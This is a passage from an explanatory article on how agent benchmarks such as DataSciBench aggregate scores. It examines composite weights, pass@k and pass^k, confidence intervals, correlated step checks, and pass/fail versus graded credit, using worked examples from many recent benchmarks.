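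The correlation stays high because the models' composite scores vary so widely, from 1.3 to 64.5. No sensible weights could lift CodeLlama-34B, which does almost nothing right, into the upper half. Among the lower 13 models, the success-heavy weights swap only one pair of neighbors. Among the upper 13, which are the ones that interest someone choosing an agent, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.80.

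The table shows the ranks of two models under different methods, calculated from the published scores. The average rank is the mean of a model's ranks on the eight separate measures.

| Method | GLM-4.6 | DeepAnalyze-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 2 | 3 |
| Success-heavy weights | 4 | 2 |
| Equal weights | 6 | 2 |
| Sub-task-heavy weights | 6 | 2 |
| Average rank | 6 | 2 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 7 | 2 |
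| Published composite | 9 | 2 |
| Completion rate alone | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy of trained models alone | 6 | 10 |
| Judge's mark alone | 17 | 5 |

DeepAnalyze-8B ranks second under every method of combining the scores because it does well on most measures. GLM-4.6's rank changes with the method because its scores are uneven, though some of that unevenness may come from differences in counting rather than from the model. Either way, weights matter little for agents that are good or bad at everything and a great deal for agents with uneven results. A correlation over all the models averages the two kinds together.

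The same thing happens on a much larger scale in general language-model rankings. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. When they removed MMLU-Pro, whose results almost duplicate those of another benchmark, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.946 with the old one, so fewer than 3 percent of model pairs changed order. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

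Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The winner changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 models ranked first at least once. With weights closer to equal, the winner still changed in 12 percent. The choice of benchmarks made a bigger difference than the weights. The best combination of four benchmarks produced a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.943, and the worst at only 0.764.

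The rankings on some recent agent benchmarks depend less on the weights. *StoreBench* (2026) tests agents that run an online store and combines business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Changing the weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 leaves the top four of seven models in place, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap. The scores change much more. Counting only business results lowers the score of the last-placed model, Muse Spark 1.2, from 0.387 to 0.226. Reliability and continuity have 30 percent of the weight but make up about 59 percent of its composite score, so the composite makes a model that is weak at running a store look more capable than it is.

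*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioral experiments, found that missing data affected its ranking more than the choice of weights did. When scores are averaged over all sessions, the ranking is the same under four sets of weights. But the order of the second, third and fourth models changes depending on whether the average covers all sessions or only the measurable ones. The benchmark therefore publishes each agent's coverage next to its composite score.

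### Why a weighted sum can mislead

**Mixed scales.** Putting every measure on a scale of 0 to 100 would fix the judge's mark in DataSciBench, but measures with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Suppose a benchmark averages the valid-output rate and the success rate, and agents score between 96 and 99 percent on the first and between 20 and 70 percent on the second. Differences in valid output can then change the average by at most 1.5 points, while differences in success can change it by up to 25, so the ranking depends almost entirely on success.

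One common correction is min-max scaling, which sets the worst agent on each measure to 0 and the best to 1. Here, a three-point difference in valid output would count as much as a 50-point difference in success. The OECD handbook notes that min-max scaling has this effect on measures with a narrow range, and that a single extreme value can distort the results.

DataSciBench counts some checks twice, because each of its five sub-task measures consists of checks that already count towards completion. Consider a hypothetical benchmark, scored the same way, with one task and five checks, including one for the existence of a chart and one for a clustering. An agent that fails either of these loses 20 points of completion, and therefore 13 points of the composite score. If it fails the chart check, it loses another five points, because the existence of charts is also a separate measure, while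 the clustering is not. Checks that also feed a separate measure therefore count for more than completion's weight of 0.65 implies.

Overlap between measures can also be less direct. In the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rank correlation between MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard is 0.96, so an average of the six benchmarks counts nearly the same ability twice. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent things a set of benchmarks measures:

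effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of λ)

Here each λ is the share of the variation between models along one independent direction. Six unrelated benchmarks with equal variation would give a value of 6, and six copies of one benchmark would give 1. The leaderboard's value is 1.7.

However, a high correlation alone doesn't prove that one measure is redundant. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. Someone building a composite index could still reasonably keep both at full weight if they capture different aspects of adopting technology. Similarly, data science agents that clean data well may also tend to train good models, but these are still separate skills that a user needs.

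The choice of measures can also set weights unintentionally. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use financial tools, takes a plain average of nine measures. A language model judges six of them, so its scores make up 67 percent of the total weight. *FinTrace* tests whether this affects the ranking by leaving out one measure at a time, giving judged and calculated measures equal weight, and replacing the mean with the median. The median ranking has a Kendall correlation of 0.974 with the original. With 13 models, that means one of the 78 pairs changed order, so the unintended weighting seems to have had little effect on the ranking.

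A score based on few tasks is noisier than one based on many, and an equal-weight average carries that noise into the combined score. If an agent has an even chance of success on every task, its score on 500 tasks will typically be within about 2 points of 50 percent, while its score on 20 tasks can easily be 11 points off. When the two scores are averaged, the 20 tasks account for 96 percent of the random variation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) finds this effect in an equal-weight average of six benchmarks, which behaves statistically like the smallest of them.

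DataSciBench's plot validity score may be an extreme case. On the 55 prompts that don't come from BigCodeBench, the only scores above zero are 15 and 10 percent, which would be consistent with as few as two checks, each run ten times. Those checks determine a quarter of the overall plot validity score, because the benchmark weights each group of prompts by its size. If there are only two such checks and GLM-4.6 had three runs of each, a single extra pass would have added 0.2 points to its composite score and moved it up to eighth, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which leads it by 0.05 points.

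A composite score can hide an agent's weakness on one sub-task behind its strengths on others. DeepAnalyze-8B ranks second on the composite with 61.1 points, and GPT-4o-mini ranks fifth with 54.2. But DeepAnalyze-8B scores only 33.3 percent on the accuracy of trained models, against 53.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini. That 20-point gap lowers DeepAnalyze-8B's composite by only one point. A business that needed a forecast could easily choose the wrong agent by picking the one with the higher composite.

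Two models with nearly equal composite scores can still differ widely on individual measures. On the 55 other prompts, GPT-4o has a composite of 24.3 and GPT-4o-mini 24.1. GPT-4o's success rate is seven points higher, but GPT-4o-mini is ten points ahead on the accuracy of trained models.

Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well any composite can represent two measures at once. If the measures have a correlation of ρ and the composite is a weighted sum of their standardized scores, its correlation with at least one of them cannot exceed:

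√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two measures have a correlation of 0.96, a composite score can have a correlation of at most 0.99 with both. For unrelated measures, the limit is 0.71. In a selected group of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and one for reasoning over long stories, which lowers the limit to 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was positive, mainly because larger models tend to be better at both. So a composite summarizes measures best when they agree, but then any one of them alone would give nearly the same ranking.

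A combined score can give easy checks the same weight as hard ones. The check that a chart exists and the check of a trained model's accuracy both have a weight of 0.05. An agent can pass the first by saving an empty image, while the second requires a model that meets a demanding threshold.

This gives developers an easy way to climb the ranking. GPT-4-Turbo passes the chart check 60 percent of the time and is 2.1 points behind DeepSeek-Coder-33B on the composite. Changing the agent software slightly so that it always saved an image under the requested name would add almost two points directly, plus some credit for completion. GPT-4-Turbo would then probably move ahead without doing any better analysis.

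*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the general strategy for rigging a plain average. A developer ranks the tests by how many points special training could gain on each, then trains for them in that order until the total gain covers the deficit. With ten tests and an average deficit of two points, the developer needs 20 extra points in total, and one neglected test may provide them all.

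### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies limit how much a high score on one sub-task can offset a low score on another. Three invented agents that do the shop's four sub-tasks many times can illustrate how the remedies differ. Agent A is excellent at cleaning, averages and charts but almost always fails the model check. Agent B is mediocre at everything. Agent C is good at the first three sub-tasks and passes the model check nearly half the time.

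| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for cleaning, averages, chart and model | 95, 95, 95, 15 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 90, 88, 92, 48 |
| Mean | 75.0 | 70.0 | **79.5** |
| Mean, or zero if any score is below 50 | 0 | **70.0** | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 59.9 | 70.0 | **76.9** |
| Harmonic mean | 40.7 | 70.0 | **73.8** |
| Average rank (lower is better) | **1.5** | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Each agent wins under at least one method, so choosing a method is as much a judgment about what matters as choosing weights.

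A composite score can be set to zero when an agent falls below a minimum on an essential measure. This would follow Zhang and colleagues' own argument, because points for charts and data quality would count only if the agent had completed enough of the core steps. It also suits users who have no use for an analysis without a working model.

The drawback of a minimum requirement is that falling just short of it reduces the whole score to zero. Agent C misses the minimum by two points and gets the same zero as agent A. In DataSciBench, a minimum of 40 percent on the accuracy of trained models would reduce the scores of 20 of the 26 models to zero, including DeepAnalyze-8B. The measure used for the minimum also has to be reliable, since a faulty check could disqualify a good agent. A minimum requirement applied to every check in every run amounts to the success rate.

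The **geometric mean** multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so a low score pulls it down much more than it would an ordinary mean. If agent A raised its model score from 15 to 25, its ordinary mean would rise by 2.5 points and its geometric mean by about 8. The OECD handbook considers this an advantage because it gives low scorers a stronger reason to improve in their weakest areas. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates several language-model rankings with the geometric mean and with the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1 ÷ score and penalizes low scores even more.

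A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. On DataSciBench's 55 other prompts, the zeros for plot validity would therefore make the geometric mean zero for 23 of the 25 models with separate results, all except GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo. With an ordinary mean, a bad check can lower the combined score by no more than that check's weight.

Geometric means suit ratios better. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, divides each model's error by that of a simple baseline. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and twice the error on another gets a geometric mean of 1, the same as the baseline, but would look worse than the baseline under the ordinary mean, which is 1.25. The benchmark limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that extreme results don't dominate. If a model crashes on a task, the benchmark assigns it the baseline's error to avoid a missing value or an arbitrary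 penalty.

Rank-based aggregation ranks the agents on each measure and then combines the ranks. This solves the problem of mixed scales, since a judge's mark out of 5 and a percentage both become first, second or third place. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) combines measures of image quality this way because they have different units and ranges.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight ways to combine ranks, all drawn from voting theory, which treat each measure as a voter. *What are the best systems?* (2022) favors the Kemeny consensus, the order that contradicts the separate rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. It reports that this method is more reliable and robust than the mean and sometimes produces a different winner.

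Ranks discard the size of differences. In the example, agent A comes first because it beats agent C by five, seven and three points on three measures, while its 33-point deficit on the model counts as just one more lost comparison. In DataSciBench, GPT-4o's lead of 0.09 points over GLM-4.6 on success would count as a full place. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) mentions the partial remedy of treating scores in the same one-point band as ties.

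An agent's average rank also depends on which other agents take part. Without agent C, agent A has an average rank of 1.25 and agent B 1.75. Suppose three weak agents join, each scoring 60 on the first three sub-tasks and 30 on the model sub-task. All three rank above agent A on the model sub-task, so agent A's average rank worsens to 2.0. Agent B stays at 1.75 and now leads, although neither agent's scores have changed. The win rate in fev-bench, which is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a random task, has the same weakness.

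The last option is to publish the separate scores and let readers weight them. In DataSciBench, GLM-4.6 ranks second on success and data accuracy, third on existing charts, tenth on completion and 17th on the judge's score. From these ranks, a developer can see that the charts and how the grader counted the steps are worth checking, which is not apparent from the model's ninth place on the composite.

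A profile also lets users apply their own priorities. A team that cares equally about finished runs and accurate models could average those two measures. DeepAnalyze-8B would then fall from second place to eighth, while GPT-4o would stay first.

Reporting sub-task scores separately leaves readers without a ready-made ranking. Someone comparing 26 models on eight measures faces 208 numbers, and many will look for a shortcut, perhaps by reading only the first column. The OECD still publishes composites for this reason, but warns that users "easily and often" misinterpret them when they can't see how the numbers were produced. In its handbook, the OECD accepts that there is no objective way to set weights and asks those who build composites to be transparent by stating their aims, testing other methods and showing which components drive each result.

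DataSciBench partly meets that standard. It reports the formula, the reasons for the weights and all eight measures for every model, so readers can recalculate GLM-4.6's rank. For its alternative weights, it reports only the correlations, not the resulting rankings. A column with each model's best and worst rank under the four sets of weights would take little space and would show that GLM-4.6 ranges from fourth to ninth.

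## How repeated runs and pass/fail grading affect rankings

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from GitHub projects. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a new agent that beats an old one by two or three points in a single run may be no better.

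Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which turns off random word choice, did not remove the variation between runs, and it lowered one agent's average success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions.

### One pass in several runs, or a pass every time

DataSciBench takes its success formula from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex. If an agent runs a task n times and passes c times, the formula estimates the chance that at least one of k runs passes:

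pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. The benchmark then averages the result over all tasks.

DataSciBench uses k = 1. The fraction is then (n − c) ÷ n, and the formula reduces to c ÷ n, the share of runs that pass.

For larger k, estimating the chance of at least one pass in k runs as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of passes in n runs, gives results that are too low on average. For example, if an agent passes once in five runs, this formula puts the chance of at least one pass in five runs at 67 percent, even though the five observed runs included a pass.

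Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service agents, proposed a measure for the opposite case. It estimates the chance that all k runs pass:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

An agent that passes a task in three runs out of ten can look excellent or hopeless, depending on the measure:

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
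| At least one of two runs passes | 1 − 21 ÷ 45 | 53% |
| At least one of five runs passes | 1 − 21 ÷ 252 | 92% |
| Both of two runs pass | 3 ÷ 45 | 7% |
| All of three runs pass | 1 ÷ 120 | 0.8% |

The chance of at least one pass is useful to someone who can recognize a correct result, such as a programmer with a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe it as the best of k attempts, picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. In their experiments, a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the tests were used to pick the best of 100. When the attempt with the highest probability under the model was picked instead, it solved only 44.5 percent.

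The shop owner has no such tests, so if five runs produce five different average order values, the owner cannot tell which one is right. For a user who cannot check the answer, the single-run rate is the chance that one analysis is correct, and the all-pass rate is the chance that the agent gets a recurring analysis right every time.

The table compares the three measures for four agents. Results for the first two agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues' programming tests. Results for the other two come from Zhang and Branson's test on eight neuroscience datasets, where success means matching the reference on every measure.

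| Agent | Runs (k) | One run | At least one pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3 | 21% | 3 of 8 datasets | None |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25% | 3 of 8 datasets | 1 of 8 datasets |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4 percent chance of passing every task, it would pass 88 percent of tasks at least once in five runs and 0.5 percent in all five. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. The gap can still be large on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three.

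The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A always passes the same 45 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, while agent B has an even chance of passing each task on any run. Agent B leads by 50 percent to 45 on single runs, and by 88 percent to 45 if a task counts as passed when at least one of three runs succeeds. If all three runs must succeed, agent A leads by 45 percent to 13.

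Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that pass. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Overall reliability also includes how well agents handle faults and rephrased requests, and how well they predict their own failures.

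A user who can't check results may prefer agent A even though it succeeds less often, because the user can learn which tasks not to give it. But consistent results can still be wrong. An agent that always joins the shop's tables on the wrong column will report the same wrong result on every run.

### How far a score could be off

Even a perfectly consistent agent would score differently on a different set of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have included. With one run per task, a success rate of p on n tasks then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

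For a success rate of 66 percent on DataSciBench's 222 tasks:

√(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 222) = 0.032, and 1.96 × 0.032 = 0.062

The interval is therefore about 6 points either way, or roughly 60 to 72 percent.

If the errors in two agents' scores were independent, the gap between the scores would be more uncertain than either score alone, because both can be off. Two agents near 66 percent would then have to differ by about 9 points to be clearly distinct. But agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so Miller recommends comparing them task by task. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the required difference drops to about 6 points. Readers can make this comparison only if a benchmark publishes its results for each task.

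By this standard, GPT-4o's 0.09-point lead over GLM-4.6 on DataSciBench is meaningless, even if the grader counted GLM-4.6's runs correctly. GPT-4-Turbo's 1.3-point lead over GPT-4o-mini is also weak evidence of which would do better on other data science tasks. Zhang and colleagues' main results table has no error bars.

The ten runs per task reduce only part of the uncertainty. Repeating a task gives a better estimate of how often the agent passes that task, but no information about tasks outside the benchmark. In Miller's example, the agent's chance of passing varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100 percent. Compared with a single run, running each task K times multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/K) ÷ 3, so even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance. The table applies this to an agent with an average success rate of 50 percent.

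| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 | 1 | 222 | ±6.6 points |
| 222 | 2 | 444 | ±5.4 points |
| 444 | 1 | 444 | ±4.7 points |
| 222 | 10 | 2,220 | ±4.2 points |
| 222 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.8 points |
| 2,220 | 1 | 2,220 | ±2.1 points |

Running ten times as many tasks once each takes as many runs as repeating every task ten times, but gives a confidence interval half as wide. Repeats are usually much less work to add, though, because new tasks need reference answers and grading code.

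Repeated runs help even less when an agent is consistent. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same verdict in all three runs on 93 percent of data-processing tasks, compared with 78 to 79 percent for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. In *ContractBench* (2026), a more general agent benchmark, 86.6 percent of model-task pairs had the same result in every run. Eight of its 33 tasks, all sensitive to timing, caused most of the variation. A benchmark could save money by repeating only the tasks whose results vary.

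Repeated runs are more useful for the narrower question of whether one agent beats another on these particular tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

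### Why steps are not independent evidence

DataSciBench has 519 checks on its 222 tasks, but checks in the same task are not independent, because they share a dataset, a plan and often an error. A completion rate therefore does not rest on more than twice as much evidence as a success rate.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gives an extreme example of how scores can vary between runs. On one task about expense claims, a Qwen model earned 80 percent of the points in one run and 10 percent in another. A Gemini model scored 10, 10 and 70 percent in its three runs. An early decision determined whether most of the later steps passed or failed, so the step scores mostly reflected that one decision.

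A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations a set of grouped ones is worth:

effective number = number of steps ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of steps per task and r is the correlation between steps of the same task. If r were 0.5, DataSciBench's 519 checks would be equivalent to about 311 independent ones. With ten checks for each of its 222 tasks, it would have 2,220 checks, equivalent to about 404 independent ones. Adding more checks per task could never raise the equivalent number above 444, which is 222 ÷ 0.5.

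Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the questions carried only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Step scores are still useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, but an error bar on a completion rate should be calculated with each task's steps as one group.

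### When pass/fail grading stops separating agents

Once most leading agents pass most tasks, success rates no longer distinguish them well enough to rank them. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but Dong and colleagues argue that much of the problem lies in the scoring. They tested this in November 2026 by re-scoring published runs from eight benchmarks.

They found that a single pass or fail per task is too coarse to separate agents with similar scores. They sorted agents into tiers, each made up of a leader and the agents that the benchmark can't reliably distinguish from it. In September 2024, the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points, and the agents fell into three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and all fell into one tier.

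The tests are also sometimes wrong. Stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing solutions and reversed the order of 8 out of 18 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the order within these pairs was mostly noise. More tasks, more runs or better tests would help make rankings more reliable, and publishing tiers instead of ranks would avoid overstating small differences.

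The other problem is that pass/fail grading gives a run that barely reaches the reference the same score as one that far exceeds it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with no perfect solution, in which better programs earn more points. If a pass means matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten models form one tier. But nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, and the contest scores divide the same ten models into three tiers.

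A single pass threshold distinguishes agents only if their ability is close to it. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's level separated the newest models again, but 89 percent of the models released before 2026 then scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues compared pass/fail grading with two kinds of graded credit. Both kinds give partial credit for results up to the reference, but only one gives extra credit for beating it. The table shows how many tiers each method separates the top ten models into, or all seven models for SWE-fficiency. SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune measure how much an agent can speed up existing code.

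| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 tier | 1 tier | 3 tiers |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 tiers | 2 tiers | 3 tiers |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 tiers | 5 tiers | 4 tiers |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 tiers | 3 tiers | 3 tiers |

Giving extra credit for beating the reference helped on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where agents often do so. On MLE-bench, medals already separated the leading models, and extreme values in some Kaggle metrics made the graded ranking less clear. Graded credit is therefore useful when agents often beat the reference, but it is not a better measure in general.

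### A score with room above the reference

For positive quantities such as running time, Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)))

J is the agent's result, J_base is the result of a simple baseline and J_ref is the result of a strong reference. G is 1 if the output is valid and 0 otherwise. A result no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. The maximum score on any task is 3.

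Suppose a shop's database query takes 60 seconds, an expert's version takes 15, and the agent's takes 5. The score is log(5 ÷ 60) ÷ log(15 ÷ 60), or 1.79. Other results would score as follows:

| Agent's query | Pass/fail with a 15-second limit | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 30 seconds | Fail | 0.50 |
| 15 seconds | Pass | 1.00 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 1.79 |
| 0.5 seconds | Pass | 3.00 (3.45 before the limit) |
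| 5 seconds, but returns the wrong rows | Fail | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so halving the time from 60 to 30 seconds counts as much as halving it from 30 to 15. It also keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5 percent of tasks would contribute 79 percent of the total under a linear score, but they contribute 11 percent under the log-ratio.

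The limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary when the reference barely beats the baseline. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the code only 0.1% faster, and without a limit that task would account for a third of the total score. For measures without a natural zero, such as many Kaggle metrics, the paper recommends (J − J_base) ÷ (J_ref − J_base) with the same limits. This is DSBench's relative performance gap with a maximum of 3.

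Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks to see what information pass/fail grading discards. The tests for these tasks measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. Pass/fail grading could not distinguish between Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on a portfolio optimization task that all three passed every time, Opus 5 sped up the code by a median factor of 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two. On a task about recovering a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

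These large differences on single tasks do not produce a clear ranking of the three models. With only three runs per task, the graded score separated just one of the three tied pairs, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that difference disappeared when the comparison covered only passing runs.

The method also requires a measure on which a result can be better than it needs to be to count as correct, and only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks have one. In the shop example, a forecast can be more accurate than the reference forecast, but an average order value is either right or wrong.

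### The case against partial credit

Graded scores can give an agent credit for doing more than the task required, by beating a reference, or for doing less, by completing only some of the steps. The main objection to graded scores concerns credit for partial completion.

To many users, a wrong analysis has no value. Zhang and Branson point out that one subtle conversion error can invalidate a whole dataset, no matter how many other decisions were sound. Chen, Tworek and colleagues took a similar view of programs, counting one as correct only if it passed every unit test. The APPS benchmark used this strict measure too, but also reported the share of tests each program passed, because so few programs passed them all.

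Agents can also earn partial credit from easy steps. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks from industrial quality control, where some steps make sense only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if a measuring gauge is unreliable, the agent should not analyse its measurements. The models carried out 92 to 100 percent of the required methods. When a check succeeded, they correctly continued 92 percent of the time, but when it failed, they stopped or changed course only 19 percent of the time. In 174 cases, an agent calculated the failing check correctly and then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

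This grading is strict because it penalizes an agent for running the forbidden analysis even if the report ignores the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47 percent of those that reached a failed check relied on the invalid evidence. That rate is still far too high for a factory manager, and counting completed steps would not reveal the problem.

Partial credit is most useful when almost every agent fails. *Messier* (2026) re-scored the same runs under different rules. On one benchmark, HarveyAI-Lab, only 0.17 percent of runs passed every check, so a developer comparing two versions of an agent would learn almost nothing from the success rate. On average, though, runs passed 29.27 percent of checks. Across three benchmarks, success rate and average share of checks passed ranked agents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.975 and 1.

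Strict grading also requires choosing a cutoff. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, a run passes if it scores at least 85 percent and has no serious weakness in any category. Under this rule, 31.7 percent of runs pass. With a cutoff of 75 percent, 53.9 percent would pass, and with a cutoff of 95 percent, 7.4 percent would. Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol ranks eighth of 19 agents by pass rate but 17th by average score, so it must do either well or badly on a task more often than its competitors do.

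*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for a partially correct one and nothing for a wrong one. Its main result is the average of these points, and it reports diagnostic scores separately. It leaves cases the grader can't decide out of the average and reports them in a separate coverage figure. But it calls the average a "pass rate", even though partially correct answers count toward it. With four correct answers, four partially correct ones and two wrong ones, the pass rate is 60 percent, but a user who can't check the answers needs to know that only 40 percent are fully correct.

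### Which tests are near their ceiling

Agents in 2026 are almost perfect at some parts of data analysis, such as loading the data in ELT-Bench, but far from perfect at others. They can also follow an explicit protocol almost without error. On 16 genetics tasks that Peng and colleagues added, the best of three OpenAI models made 136 of 138 decisions correctly when the instructions set out the rules for each check.

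The industrial tasks in the same benchmark are much harder. Depending on the model, agents solved 23 to 37 percent of them in at least one of three runs and 10 to 29 percent in all three. Part of the difficulty comes from the instructions, which did not say that stopping early could count as finishing. When the prompt did say so, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23 to 79 percent. But it stopped more often when it should have continued, and its share of correct decisions after a successful check fell from 82 to 67 percent.

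Agents also score low on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford University. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' own work and include data analysis, simulation and mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at release, with 30.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4 percent. Scores are low partly because reviewers rejected tasks that leading agents could already solve easily. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the top score could be as large as 11 points either way.

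Plotly, a company that sells analytics software, tests models on an exam of 43 data analysis questions. In its *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, from November 2026, GPT-4o passes 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol passes 39. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Sol answer all 43 correctly, so the exam can no longer rank them.

Giving credit for exceeding the reference would not help with questions that have one right answer, so separating these four models would take harder questions or more of them. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because an agent that fails 7 percent of such questions would still have about a 4 percent chance of passing all 43.
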